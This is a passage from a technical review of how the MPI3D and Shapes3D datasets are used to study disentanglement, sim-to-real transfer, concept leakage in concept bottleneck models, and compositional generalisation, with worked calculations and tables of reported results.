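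The reconstructions give an idea of what went wrong. Models trained on toy images failed completely on photographs. Models trained on realistic images nearly always reproduced the background colour, the camera height and the position of the arm, but they often got the object wrong. The object takes up only a small part of the picture, so its properties are "quiet" concepts of the kind Kazhdan and colleagues later described. This would be a problem for a concept model, because people are most likely to choose the object's colour and shape as concepts.

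Simulation was more useful for choosing a model. The researchers picked the combination of method and setting that did best on simulated images, according to a randomly chosen score. They then compared it on photographs with a randomly picked combination, again using a random score and a random seed. If simulation were uninformative, the combination chosen on simulated images would win half the time. It won 72% of the time when those images were realistic and 78% when they were toy images.

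This procedure transfers only the choice of method and setting. The network must still be trained on photographs, and an unlucky seed can still make it perform poorly. The advantage is larger than Locatello and colleagues found when they transferred settings between unrelated datasets, perhaps because the three versions of MPI3D show the same scene. But the procedures differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Gondal and colleagues were surprised that the toy images gave better results than the realistic ones, but with only 30 combinations and three seeds each, the six-point gap may be due to chance. A random choice is also a weak baseline, since a model can beat it and still separate the factors poorly.

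Simulated images can also help prepare the network. A 2019 NeurIPS competition used MPI3D, and Seitzer's *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge* (2020) describes an entry that came second in the first stage. The entry passed the images through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a VAE on the output. A follow-up report with the same main title describes the second-stage entry, in which that network was first tuned on labels from the toy and realistic versions, which are rendered and so don't need labelling by hand.

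### Transfer with a hundred labels

Those 270 models learned without labels. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer with labels for about 100 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. Their method, DEAR, trains an encoder together with an image generator. They compared it with TCVAE, a relative of FactorVAE, and gave TCVAE labels too.

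They scored both with a variant of Kim and Mnih's fixed-factor procedure. The labels assign each unit to a factor in advance, so a trial counts as correct only if the least variable unit is the one assigned to the fixed factor.

| Trained on | Tested on | DEAR | TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic simulation | Realistic simulation | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Realistic simulation | Photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 |
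| Photographs | Realistic simulation | 0.56 | 0.34 |

A choice unrelated to the fixed factor would be right at most one time in seven, or 0.14, so the encoders kept some information about the factors. But DEAR's score fell by about half when it moved from simulation to photographs. The change of image source caused the drop, even though people can hardly tell the two kinds of image apart. The difficulty of photographs can't explain it alone, because DEAR did just as well on photographs when it had trained on them, and its score also fell when it moved from photographs to simulation.

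These results are several years old, and newer encoders pretrained on millions of photographs may transfer better. Neither study tested a CBM. Still, the results are a reason to test a "red" unit trained on free simulated labels on photographs before assuming it will work there.

### Can the factors be read from the image?

MPI3D's labels give the platform's settings, which a person or a network may not be able to work out from a picture. Gondal and colleagues considered this problem for the arm. Because each printed object looks the same after certain rotations, they made sure that neither joint turned the object about an axis of symmetry.

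The best of the 270 models separated camera height, background colour, object size and the two joints, though imperfectly. These models did poorly on some shapes, such as the pyramid and the cone, and on some colours, such as olive and brown. Gondal and colleagues suggested that these differences change too few pixels to matter much in training.

Low resolution is another possible explanation. Shrinking a photograph from 512 to 64 pixels across merges each 8-by-8 block of pixels into one. A small cone and a small pyramid may then look so similar that no method could tell them apart reliably.

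One can distinguish these explanations by training a network with labels for every factor and checking which factors it learns. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues did this on MPI3D-real at 64 by 64 pixels in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). Their main experiment used networks trained without labels. Such a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar ones to different pictures. According to their theory, the representation should keep whatever the alterations leave unchanged and discard whatever they change. If the alterations distort the colours, for example, it should lose the colours but keep the object's shape and the arm's position.

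They used R², the share of a factor's variance that the predictions explain, to measure how well each factor could be predicted. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The last two rows below are the two joints, labeled with the names used in later papers.

| Factor | With labels, original images | With labels, distorted colours | Without labels, distorted colours |
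|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Object shape | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Object size | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Camera height | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Background colour | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Arm, horizontal axis | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Arm, vertical axis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Even with labels and undistorted images, the network consistently recovered only five of the seven factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues concluded that shape and size are somewhat ambiguous in the images themselves.

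The last column is misleading without the other two. Shape scores 0.00 there, although the theory predicts that it should survive. A network trained on the shape labels reached only 0.11 on the same distorted images, so there was little for the unlabelled method to recover. Background colour also scores low, at 0.09, but the labelled network reached 0.93, so the information was available and the unlabelled method discarded it, as the theory predicts.

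For the vertical axis of the arm, the comparison counts against the method. The network trained with labels predicted the axis perfectly, and under the theory the network trained without labels should also retain this information, yet it scored only 0.42. On another dataset, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggested that a network may drop such information because it can tell the training pictures apart without it.

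### How far to trust the low scores

R² is an odd measure for shape. It requires a number for each shape, and the six shapes have no natural order. Suppose we number them from 0 to 5, which gives a variance of about 2.92. One imaginary network cannot tell shape 0 from 1, 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Its best guesses are the midpoints 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, so its squared error is always 0.25:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.25}{2.92} \approx 0.91$$

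Another network confuses 0 with 5, 1 with 4, and 2 with 3. The midpoint of every pair is 2.5, the overall average, so the network's R² is 0. Both networks have narrowed six shapes down to two, and each would name the right shape half the time. A score of 0.25 therefore shows that the labelled network could not identify the shapes reliably, but not how much it had learned about them. Classification accuracy would be a better measure.

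Size has only two values, so its R² of 0.61 is easier to interpret. A network that always predicts one of the two sizes, and is wrong in a fraction *e* of pictures, has an R² of 1 − 4*e*, so 0.61 corresponds to an error rate of about 10%. A network that outputs the correct size for 61% of the pictures and the midpoint between the two sizes for the rest would also score 0.61, but it would be wrong about 20% of the time if it had to pick one size.

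*Autoencoder for Synthetic to Real Generalization* removed all the small objects from MPI3D because even people could not always tell them apart. It used images 128 pixels across, twice the usual width.

Other results suggest that at least some shapes are recognisable. *Mutual Information Based Method for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Video Representation* (2020) turned MPI3D-real into short videos of the moving arm. In its examples, an older method, DRNET, reconstructed a cube as a cylinder, while the paper's own method produced a sharp cube, so the difference between the two shapes was visible in those videos. However, a video gives several views of the object, and a few chosen examples are weak evidence about the dataset as a whole.

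DEAR could score 0.96 on photographs even if its representation barely captured shape. The score could hardly have exceeded six sevenths, or 0.86, if one of the seven factors had failed completely, but it requires only that the "shape" unit vary less than the others when shape is fixed. If shape accounts for a quarter of that unit's variance, fixing it reduces the variance to 75% of its usual level, while the other units stay near 100%. With enough images per trial, the "shape" unit would have the lowest relative variance every time, even though nobody could read the shape from it with confidence.

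### Why the labelled check comes first

When a method fails to recover a factor, either the method lost the information or the image didn't contain it. We can often find out which by training a network on the factor's labels. That network should use images with the same resolution and any distortions the original images had, and preferably the same architecture as the model under test. If it recovers the factor, the original method lost the information.

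If both fail, the result is inconclusive. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used a small encoder and trained it on all seven factors at once, for no longer than the networks trained without labels. A larger network might read shape and size better, so their scores are a lower limit on how much information about these factors the images contain. Current networks are much stronger than those of 2021, so the check is worth repeating for anyone who uses MPI3D-real today.

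*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) reports much lower disentanglement on MPI3D-real than on Shapes3D, both for VAEs and for methods that look for concepts in a trained VAE's latent code. The paper attributes this to poorly trained VAEs, citing their blurred reconstructions. That is plausible, but the blurring does not show how much of the shortfall would remain with a better encoder. Some of it might remain for shape and size.

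A CBM trains on labels for its concepts, so its concept accuracy already provides part of the check. It provides nothing for the nuisance factors, and these matter when one measures leakage. A representation *Z* that a network computes from an image *X* cannot contain more information about a nuisance factor *N* than the image does:

$$I(N;Z \mid C) \le I(N;X \mid C)$$

If the image hardly reveals the object's size, the right-hand side is small, and every model, even a badly designed one, will appear to leak little about size. Camera height and background colour are much better choices for a leakage test on MPI3D-real, because the labelled network predicted both almost perfectly. They are also better choices for a filtered grid made from these photographs.

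*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), where CRL stands for causal representation learning, tests its model on other robot-arm images, in which the arm has six joints. A single camera does not show all their movements clearly, so the researchers first scored only the three joints that move in the plane of the picture. The recovered variables had an average correlation of at least 0.94 with the true angles. After adding a second camera, the researchers scored all six joints, and the model separated every one.

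## Removing factor combinations so that the label is determined

MPI3D and Shapes3D have independent factors, which makes them good for measuring leakage but poor prediction tasks for a concept model. In Shapes3D, each of the four shapes makes up a quarter of the small red objects, whatever the floor and wall look like. A CBM that reported colour and scale perfectly could only guess the shape. Nuisance factors wouldn't help it either, so the full grid can't be used to test what a network does with a nuisance factor that is useful for the task. Almudévar and colleagues created such a factor by deleting images until the shape depended on the other factors.

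### Eight images

The smallest grid that shows the idea has two colours, two positions and two shapes, which makes eight images. Colour is the concept, position is a nuisance factor and shape is the task label. For each pair of colour and position, we keep one shape and delete the other. In the four remaining images, colour and position together determine the shape.

There are 16 ways to choose the four images, and the table compares two of them. Under the first rule, red objects are cubes and blue objects are spheres. Under the second, red objects on the left and blue objects on the right are cubes, and all others are spheres.

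| Colour | Position | Shape | Shape follows colour | Shape follows the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | left | cube | keep | keep |
| red | left | sphere | delete | delete |
| red | right | cube | keep | delete |
| red | right | sphere | delete | keep |
| blue | left | cube | delete | delete |
| blue | left | sphere | keep | keep |
| blue | right | cube | delete | keep |
| blue | right | sphere | keep | delete |

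Both rules leave a dataset in which the label is fully determined, but they create very different tasks for a concept model. When shape follows colour, a model can label every image correctly from colour alone. Position is irrelevant to the label, so training does not push the encoder to include it in the "red" score.

Suppose the shape is determined by whether colour and position match. One red object is then a cube and the other a sphere, so a model given only the colour is right half the time, and so is a model given only the position. In the notation used earlier for leakage, $I(Y;C) = 0$ bits and $I(Y;N \mid C) = 1$ bit. To do better than chance, the model needs information that the colour doesn't provide, and joint training rewards the encoder for including it in the "red" score.

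A linear label predictor also can't represent the match rule, even if it receives both colour and position. It scores each image by adding one contribution for colour and one for position. The two cubes (red left and blue right) together include each contribution once, as do the two spheres (red right and blue left), so the cubes' scores have the same sum as the spheres' scores. The predictor therefore can't give both cubes a high score and both spheres a low one.

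Eight of the 16 choices lie between these extremes. In these, one colour always has the same shape and the other has both, so colour alone gives 75% accuracy. The average over all 16 is also 75%. A randomly drawn rule therefore usually lets the concept predict the label somewhat better than chance. The effect is weaker in the large grids.

Deleting images this way makes the shape depend on colour and position. Colour and position remain independent of each other, because each of their four pairs still occurs once.

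### The two filtered grids

Almudévar and colleagues applied this procedure to MPI3D and Shapes3D. In both, they predicted the object's shape and divided the other factors as follows, with the number of values in brackets.

| Role | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Task label, *y* | object shape (6) | object shape (4) |
| Concepts, *c* | object colour (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3) | object colour (10), scale (8) |
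| Relevant nuisance, $n_y$ | arm, horizontal axis (40) | floor colour (10), wall colour (10) |
| Irrelevant nuisance, $n_{\bar y}$ | arm, vertical axis (40) | orientation (15) |

The ordinary CBMs and CEMs in the comparison accept only yes-or-no concepts, so a factor with *m* values becomes *m* separate concepts. For example, "object colour" in Shapes3D becomes "red", "orange" and eight others.

For each combination of the concepts and the relevant nuisance factors, the filter keeps the images with one shape and removes the rest. For example, a small red object on a purple floor in front of a green wall might always be a cube, while the same object in front of a blue wall might always be a pill. The filter does not depend on orientation, the irrelevant nuisance factor, so the cube still appears in all 15 orientations.

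The paper does not give the sizes of the filtered datasets, but they can be calculated if exactly one shape remains per combination. MPI3D has 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 = 4,320 combinations of concepts and relevant nuisance factors. Each combination keeps one shape at 40 positions of the vertical axis, which leaves 172,800 images, a sixth of the original. Shapes3D has 10 × 8 × 10 × 10 = 8,000 combinations with 15 orientations each, which leaves 120,000 images, a quarter of the original.

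As in the small example, the concepts stay independent of the nuisance factors, so a "red" score that predicts the floor colour is still a sign of leakage, as on the full grid.

Researchers differ in which factors they treat as concepts and which as nuisance factors. Debole and colleagues treated floor colour, wall colour and shape as concepts in their task of finding red pills. These concepts determined the label completely, so they needed no filter and had no relevant nuisance factor. A "purple floor" unit was a correct part of their model, whereas information about a purple floor is leakage in the experiment of Almudévar and colleagues.

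### What the concepts alone can predict

How often a model could predict the right shape using only the concepts, as a perfect bottleneck would require, depends on how the surviving shapes were chosen. The following calculation is not from the paper, and it assumes that each combination received its shape at random, with all shapes equally likely.

In the filtered Shapes3D, small red objects appear with 100 pairs of floor and wall colours, and each pair has one shape. A hypothetical draw might give 29 cubes, 26 spheres, 23 pills and 22 cylinders. A model given only "small" and "red" can't distinguish these 100 settings, so it does best by always answering "cube", which is right 29% of the time. For small blue objects, the most common shape might be the pill, with 31 settings. The concepts-only limit is the most common shape's share, averaged over all the concept combinations.

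Let *k* be the number of shapes and *n* the number of relevant-nuisance settings for each concept combination. Each shape receives *n/k* settings on average. For reasonably large *n*, the count for shape *i* behaves like

$$N_i \approx \frac{n}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\,(Z_i - \bar{Z})$$

where $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables and $\bar{Z}$ is their average. Subtracting the average ensures that the counts add up to *n*. The average has an expected value of zero, so the expected size of the largest count depends only on *E*, the expected maximum of *k* standard normal variables. Dividing that count by *n* gives the limit:

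$$\text{best accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n}{k} + E\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\right) = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{E}{\sqrt{kn}}$$

The first term is the accuracy of a blind guess. The second is the accuracy gained from uneven draws, which shrinks as *n* grows because larger samples are more even. *E* is 1.267 for six shapes and 1.029 for four.

| | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, *k* | 6 | 4 |
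| Relevant-nuisance settings, *n* | 40 | 100 |
| Blind guess, 1/*k* | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Concepts-only limit, from the formula | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Concepts-only limit, without the normal approximation | 25.2% | 30.2% |
| Reported for the most constrained model | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The last row comes from Almudévar and colleagues, who propose the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM) as a remedy for leakage. MCBM adds a term to the training loss that pulls each concept score towards a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, regardless of anything else in the picture. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences hard to use. A setting called γ controls the strength of the added loss term, and the most constrained version of MCBM has the highest γ.

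The reported accuracies are close to the calculated limits, and on Shapes3D they match to a tenth of a percentage point. That match is partly luck, because redrawing the shapes at random would typically move either limit by about 0.3 points. Within that margin, the MCBM predicts the shape about as well as is possible from the concepts alone.

Other rules for assigning shapes would give different limits. If the shapes were dealt out in turn, so that each concept combination had every shape as evenly as possible, the limit would be 25% on Shapes3D. On MPI3D it would be 17.5%, because 40 arm positions can't be divided equally among six shapes and the most common shape gets seven. If shape followed object colour, the limit would be 100%. The reported figures fit a random assignment much better than any of these rules on both grids. This evidence is indirect, because a model that leaked a little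 under an evenly balanced rule could reach the same accuracy. Only the code that produced the filtered datasets could confirm how the shapes were chosen.

The limit also assumes that the label predictor can learn a separate answer for each concept combination (80 in Shapes3D and 108 in MPI3D). A single linear layer can only add a contribution from the colour to one from the scale, so it couldn't represent most random tables of answers and would usually fall short of the limit even with perfect concepts.

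### A good model has to do badly

A CBM with 99% accuracy on the filtered Shapes3D would have failed as a bottleneck, because its colour and scale concepts can support only about 30%. In most papers, by contrast, a CBM that matches an ordinary network's accuracy counts as a success. Almudévar and colleagues accept the lower accuracy, saying that removing the nuisance information must reduce task performance if the concepts are incomplete.

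Partial leakage would give intermediate limits. If the scores also revealed the floor colour, only the ten wall colours would remain unknown, and with *n* = 10 the limit would rise to just over 40%. If they revealed the wall colour as well, the limit would be 100%.

Task accuracy can therefore show that the label predictor uses leaked information, which a probe cannot show. If a model clearly exceeds the concepts-only limit on new images, its label predictor must be using something besides the concepts. But a model at the limit might still encode leaked information, such as the object's orientation, which can't improve accuracy because it has no bearing on the shape.

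For datasets without a known rule, researchers can estimate the limit by training a classifier on the true concept labels. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) calls such a classifier an oracle and uses its accuracy to show how much information the concepts contain. An oracle learns from a finite number of examples, so its accuracy may be lower than the true limit, and a concept model that beats it has not necessarily leaked.

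The same paper tries to remove extra information directly with what it calls a hard bottleneck, which rounds every concept prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. In the earlier example of leakage, the "red" scores of 0.9 for purple floors and 0.8 for orange ones would both become 1. On CUB, rounding substantially reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CBM, although the model had learned the concepts about as well as before. This suggests that the label predictor had relied on information that rounding removed. Some of that information may have been legitimate, since a score of 0.6 for "curved beak" can reflect real uncertainty about the beak. An object's colour in Shapes3D is rarely uncertain in this way, so rounding should reduce the accuracy of a CBM with accurate concepts to roughly the concepts-only limit.

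### How much the concepts contribute

A random rule makes the concepts nearly useless on their own. In the filtered Shapes3D, knowing the object's colour and scale removes only about 0.02 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the shape. On MPI3D, the four concepts remove about 0.09 of 2.58 bits. The concepts are useful only in combination with the relevant nuisance factors, as colour was under the match rule.

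Few practical concept models would have such an incomplete list of concepts. A list of bird attributes may omit a few that separate similar species, but it usually narrows down the species a great deal. The filtered grids therefore put unusually strong pressure on the encoder to leak. They are a good stress test for methods meant to prevent leakage, but a poor guide to how much an ordinary CBM leaks when its concepts are nearly complete.

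Changing the rule could reduce the pressure toward leakage. If the object's colour determined the shape for eight of the ten colours, and the floor and wall mattered only for the other two, the concepts-only limit would rise to about 86%. A series of such rules would show how leakage grows as the concepts become less complete. The filtering procedure can implement these rules without new images, but a single random rule tests only one point near the bottom of the range of completeness.

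*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* builds this kind of adjustment into a family of synthetic datasets called ConceptShapes. A parameter *s* sets how closely the concepts are tied to the label. At *s* = 0.5 the concepts don't help, and all the models become more accurate as *s* rises. The hybrid models, which can also use image information that doesn't pass through the concepts, did no worse than an ordinary network at *s* = 0.5. The paper suggests that they learned to give the concept layer little weight. A standard CBM can't bypass its concept layer, so when the concepts don't help, it must either perform badly or leak.

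### An arbitrary rule

Almudévar and colleagues treat the deleted combinations as invalid, but only by stipulation. The Shapes3D renderer can draw a small red sphere on a purple floor, and the original dataset contains 15 pictures of one for each wall colour. In MPI3D, the robot arm held every printed object at every angle. Floor and shape are connected in the filtered datasets only because someone deleted the exceptions.

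An experimenter who stipulates the rule knows exactly which factors matter, but the form of the rule may affect the results. Under a random rule, knowing the shape for a purple floor does not help predict the shape for a slightly bluer one, so a network has to learn thousands of unrelated facts. Relations in nature are usually more regular. A bird photographed on open water is more likely to be a gull than a wren, whatever the exact colour of the water. A network could learn such a regularity from few examples, and might rely on it more readily than on a table of 8,000 arbitrary entries.

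The rule also complicates interventions. Suppose the encoder misreads a red cube as blue and a person corrects the "red" and "blue" scores. The correct label is clear, since the picture shows a cube. But suppose the encoder reads the picture correctly and the person changes "red" to "blue" to see what the model would predict for a blue object. The rule might then require a pill, whereas a person would expect a blue cube, because painting an object doesn't change its shape. The intervention can test whether the model has learned the stipulated rule, but the rule doesn't describe what would happen if someone repainted the object.

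### The answer is still in the picture

A more serious difficulty is that the filter leaves the shape visible in every image. To get the shape past the bottleneck, an encoder can either pass on the floor and wall colours, so that the label predictor can look up the shape in the table, or recognise the shape directly and pass that on.

On Shapes3D, the second option looks much easier, because the objects are large and clearly drawn and there are only four shapes. A network could learn the table, since each entry appears with 15 orientations and almost every entry would turn up in a random training set, but it doesn't need to. The factors called "relevant" predict the label, but a network that ignores them can still get every label right.

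Shape may be harder to recognise in MPI3D. The network that von Kügelgen and colleagues trained on labelled photographs predicted the angle of the horizontal axis almost perfectly but had great difficulty with shape. If a network can't distinguish a cone from a pyramid, the arm's angle could help it choose between them, provided it has learned the corresponding part of the table. A network therefore probably gains more from using the rule on the photographs than on the rendered rooms.

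The visible shape also affects how to interpret a leakage measurement. In the four images where shape follows the match, an encoder could ignore position and still produce a "red" score with four different values, one for each combination of colour and shape. A probe given the true colour and this score can recover the position, because a red cube, for example, is always on the left. The measure $I(N;Z \mid C)$ is then 1 bit, the maximum, although the score adds only the shape to the known colour.

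This is leakage, because shape is not part of the concept "red", but it isn't evidence that the network encodes position. The size of the effect in the large grids depends on how much the shape reveals about each nuisance factor once the concepts are known. Under random assignment, knowing the shape removes about 2.5 of the 5.3 bits of uncertainty about the horizontal axis in MPI3D. For the floor colour in Shapes3D, it removes only about 0.2 of 3.3 bits, because the unknown wall colour obscures the connection. A high leakage score for the horizontal axis could therefore come largely from leaked shapes, but a high score for floor colour could not. The irrelevant nuisance factors, the vertical axis and the orientation, avoid this problem because they are independent of the shape. A probe can predict them only if the scores contain information about them directly.

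Researchers can remove the visible answer by computing a new label from the factors. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) does this with Shapes3D in an experiment on learning many tasks at once. For each task, it includes or excludes each of the six factors with equal probability and draws a random weight for every factor it includes. The label is the weighted sum of those factors plus a little noise:

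$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the list of factor values and *w* is the list of weights, half of which are zero on average. One task might depend on floor colour and scale, and another on shape, orientation and wall colour. The paper uses these tasks to study disentanglement, but the same approach would work for testing leakage in concept bottlenecks. One could keep all 480,000 images, assign each combination of concepts and relevant nuisance factors a made-up class from 1 to 4, and have the model predict the class.

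With randomly assigned classes, the concepts-only limit would still be about 30%. But no object in the picture would display the class, so a network could beat that limit only by using the floor or wall colour. The label would no longer mean anything to a person, as "cube" does, but that seems a minor drawback in a test of whether information gets through the bottleneck.

The images deleted to make the filtered version can be used to test what a trained model has learned, because the visible shape in each one contradicts the rule. Shapes3D has 360,000 of these images and MPI3D has 864,000. If the rule pairs small red objects on a particular floor with cubes, the deleted images show a small red sphere, cylinder or pill on that floor. A model that answers "sphere" for the sphere is recognising the shape, and one that answers "cube" is relying on the rule.

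## Holding out or correlating factor combinations

The filter deletes images so that chosen factors determine the label. Two other alterations leave the labels alone and change which factor values occur together in training. In the first, researchers keep some combinations for testing, although each individual value still appears in training. For example, a network may train on pills and on large objects but never on a large pill. This tests whether it can recognise a property in a new combination. In the second, researchers sample images so that two factors are correlated, for example so that most large objects are red. This tests whether the network learns to separate two properties that usually go together.

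Most of the held-out experiments below train networks to predict the factors from labelled images. Such a network is a CBM without the label predictor, so the results are relevant to concept accuracy, although none of these studies tested a complete CBM.

### Removing a corner of the grid

A full grid of factor combinations has one axis per factor. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) splits this grid into training and test sets in three ways. The composition split holds out a corner of the grid for testing. The interpolation split holds out values at regular intervals along each axis, and the extrapolation split holds out values beyond the training range, such as the largest sizes.

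"Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain" tested more than 2,000 models from 17 approaches on four datasets, including Shapes3D and MPI3D-real. The approaches ranged from VAEs trained without labels to large networks pretrained on photographs. All of them struggled to generalize, and they did worse on realistic images than on artificial ones. When a factor took a value outside the training range, the networks tended to predict a value inside it. Their predictions for the other factors stayed fairly accurate, provided only one factor was unfamiliar. This is mildly encouraging for concept models, because an unfamiliar floor colour need not make the shape prediction wrong.

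These results are now mostly of historical interest. The networks predicted a number for each factor, and Schott and colleagues scored them with R², which has the drawbacks for shape described earlier.

### How unfamiliar is a combination?

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) point out that "unseen combination" can mean very different things. A large purple pill on a green floor is a new combination even if training lacked only that exact scene, but it is much less familiar if training contained no large pills, no purple pills and no large purple objects.

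Their similarity index, *c*, is the number of factor values that the least familiar test images share with their closest training image. For *I* labelled factors, *c* = *I* means the test combinations also occur in training, and *c* = 0 means some test images have no familiar factor values. Intermediate settings of *c* test new combinations of familiar factor values, and *c* = 1 is the hardest of these.

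To build a split, one reserves some values of every factor. An image goes into the training set if it has at most *c* reserved values, and into the test set if it has more. A test image with *h* reserved values shares *I* − *h* + *c* of its *I* factor values with its closest training image.

On Shapes3D, Camposampiero and colleagues labelled every factor except orientation, so *I* = 5. For *c* = 1, they reserved three of the ten colours for each of the floor, wall and object, the last two of the eight sizes, and one shape, which is the pill if the shapes are numbered in the usual order. Pills appear in training only with unreserved colours and sizes. This split puts 57% of the images in the training set and 43% in the test set.

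The thresholds also show that the test is milder than "*c* = 1" suggests. Of the test combinations, 68% have exactly two reserved values, so they share four of their five values with some training image. Only 54 of the 13,772 test combinations have five reserved values and so share only one value with any training image. An average over the test set therefore mainly reflects the easier cases.

Earlier studies used different values of *c* without stating them. According to Camposampiero and colleagues, Montero and colleagues used *c* = 1, whereas Schott and colleagues removed a single corner, which corresponds to *c* = *I* − 1, the mildest test of new combinations. The second classification is open to question because Schott and colleagues wrote that at least two factors of a test image form an unseen combination, which could also describe *c* = 1.

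Montero and colleagues also held out only one pair of factors at a time. Covering every pair this way takes a separate training run for each, so a dataset with five factors requires ten runs per model, while the new procedure requires only one run in total.

### Results on Shapes3D

The 2025 study comprised more than 5,000 training runs. The models included convolutional networks (ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt), transformers (ViT and Swin) and a fully connected network (MLP). In an "explicitly disentangled" (ED) model, each factor has its own ResNet-18, so errors in predicting the shape cannot alter the network that predicts the colour. A prediction counts as correct only if every labelled factor is right.

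The table gives accuracy in percent on Shapes3D. "Familiar" refers to images set aside at random from the training combinations.

| Network | Familiar | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 80.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| MLP | 100.0 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 100.0 | 91.6 | 67.6 |

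The networks perform the same on familiar images and differ only on the held-out combinations. The drop from *c* = 2 to *c* = 1 suggests that many networks learn some properties jointly. A network that recognises "large pill" as a single pattern can handle a large pill in a new colour only if its training data included other large pills.

At *c* = 0 every network scored zero. The scoring made this practically inevitable, since each test image has at least one value that never appeared in training, and a classifier can't learn a class without examples.

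Pretraining on ImageNet usually made the results worse. However, Camposampiero and colleagues pretrained only ResNets and DenseNets, so this may not hold for newer encoders trained on far larger collections of images. They tried longer training only on three other datasets, where it did not help either, even with up to 240 times as many steps for a ResNet-101.

### Results on MPI3D

The photographs were harder for the models. At *c* = 1, a ResNet-18 got every labelled factor right in 41.6% of test images, and the ED model in 70.8%. Camposampiero and colleagues left object size out of the labelled factors here because reserving one of its two values would have removed too many images.

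A second experiment included size. Each network predicted only two factors, and its training data lacked about 10% of the combinations of their values. The next table shows averages over the pairs of factors.

| Network | Shapes3D, held out | MPI3D, familiar | MPI3D, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED | 96.9 | 100.0 | 64.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 45.5 |
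| ConvNeXt-Base | 93.8 | 99.6 | 39.7 |
| ViT | 74.7 | 98.8 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 68.5 | 99.9 | 16.4 |
| MLP | 21.3 | 96.3 | 3.3 |

In the column of familiar MPI3D images, a ResNet-18 averages almost 100% across factors that include shape and size, so it cannot often confuse either. The images were only 64 pixels across and slightly blurred, but this did not hide the shape. The result is evidence against an explanation from von Kügelgen and colleagues, who found that even a network trained with labels recovered shape and size poorly and suspected that the photographs were ambiguous. However, the familiar test images have near-copies in training, so the network may recognise the shapes only in views close to those it trained on.

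Almost all networks did poorly on new combinations of shape and size in every dataset that had both factors. On MPI3D, new combinations of size and camera height were also difficult. A plausible reason is that both factors affect how large the object appears in the picture, so a network can label familiar combinations correctly without identifying each factor separately.

The ED model needs a whole network for each factor, which increases the number of parameters by 300% to 600%. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose attribute invariant networks (AINs), which give each factor its own first layer and classifier but share all the layers in between. An AIN based on ResNet-18 reached 54.0% on MPI3D at *c* = 1, with at most 16% more parameters than the ordinary network.

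Even with complete separation, the ED model is wrong on 29% of the MPI3D test images. Separate training signals prevent errors about size from changing the shape network, but that network still receives the whole image and can use size if it helps predict shape in the training images. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees independence between the factors. For a CBM, a separate encoder for each concept may help but would not by itself ensure that the "pill" score depends only on shape.

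In a further test, two labels were disturbed in 10% of the MPI3D training images and the labels for colour and one arm joint were removed. A ResNet-50 scored 38% at *c* = 1, 58% at *c* = 2 and 75% at *c* = 3. The ED model scored 71%, 68% and 83% at the same values, so greater familiarity did not always improve accuracy.

The 2025 study's results were similar to those of Schott and colleagues on Shapes3D and much better on MPI3D. The two studies used different networks and image processing, and the networks in the newer study choose among classes instead of predicting numbers. Camposampiero and colleagues could not say which difference matters.

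### Describing an image in symbols

*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* uses the composition splits of Schott and colleagues to test a representation learned without factor labels. One network, the sender, turns an image into a short string of symbols, and another, the receiver, reconstructs the image from the string. The aim is for the symbols to stand for separate properties, as words do, so that the sender can encode new combinations.

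The researchers then trained a small classifier on 1,000 labelled images to predict the factors from the strings. They compared the method, called CELEBI, with a β-VAE. All scores below are for held-out combinations.

| Dataset | Method | DCI disentanglement | Accuracy on categorical factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 0.045 | 70% |
| | CELEBI | 0.112 | 45% |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.031 | 58% |
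| | CELEBI | 0.137 | 54% |

CELEBI has the higher disentanglement scores, but the classifier predicts the categorical factors less accurately from its strings. On MPI3D, its strings gave a lower root-mean-square error for the continuous factors (14.8 against 21.8). All the disentanglement scores are low, and without scores for familiar combinations, one cannot tell how much of this is due to the split and how much to representations that were already poor.

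### Sampling two factors together

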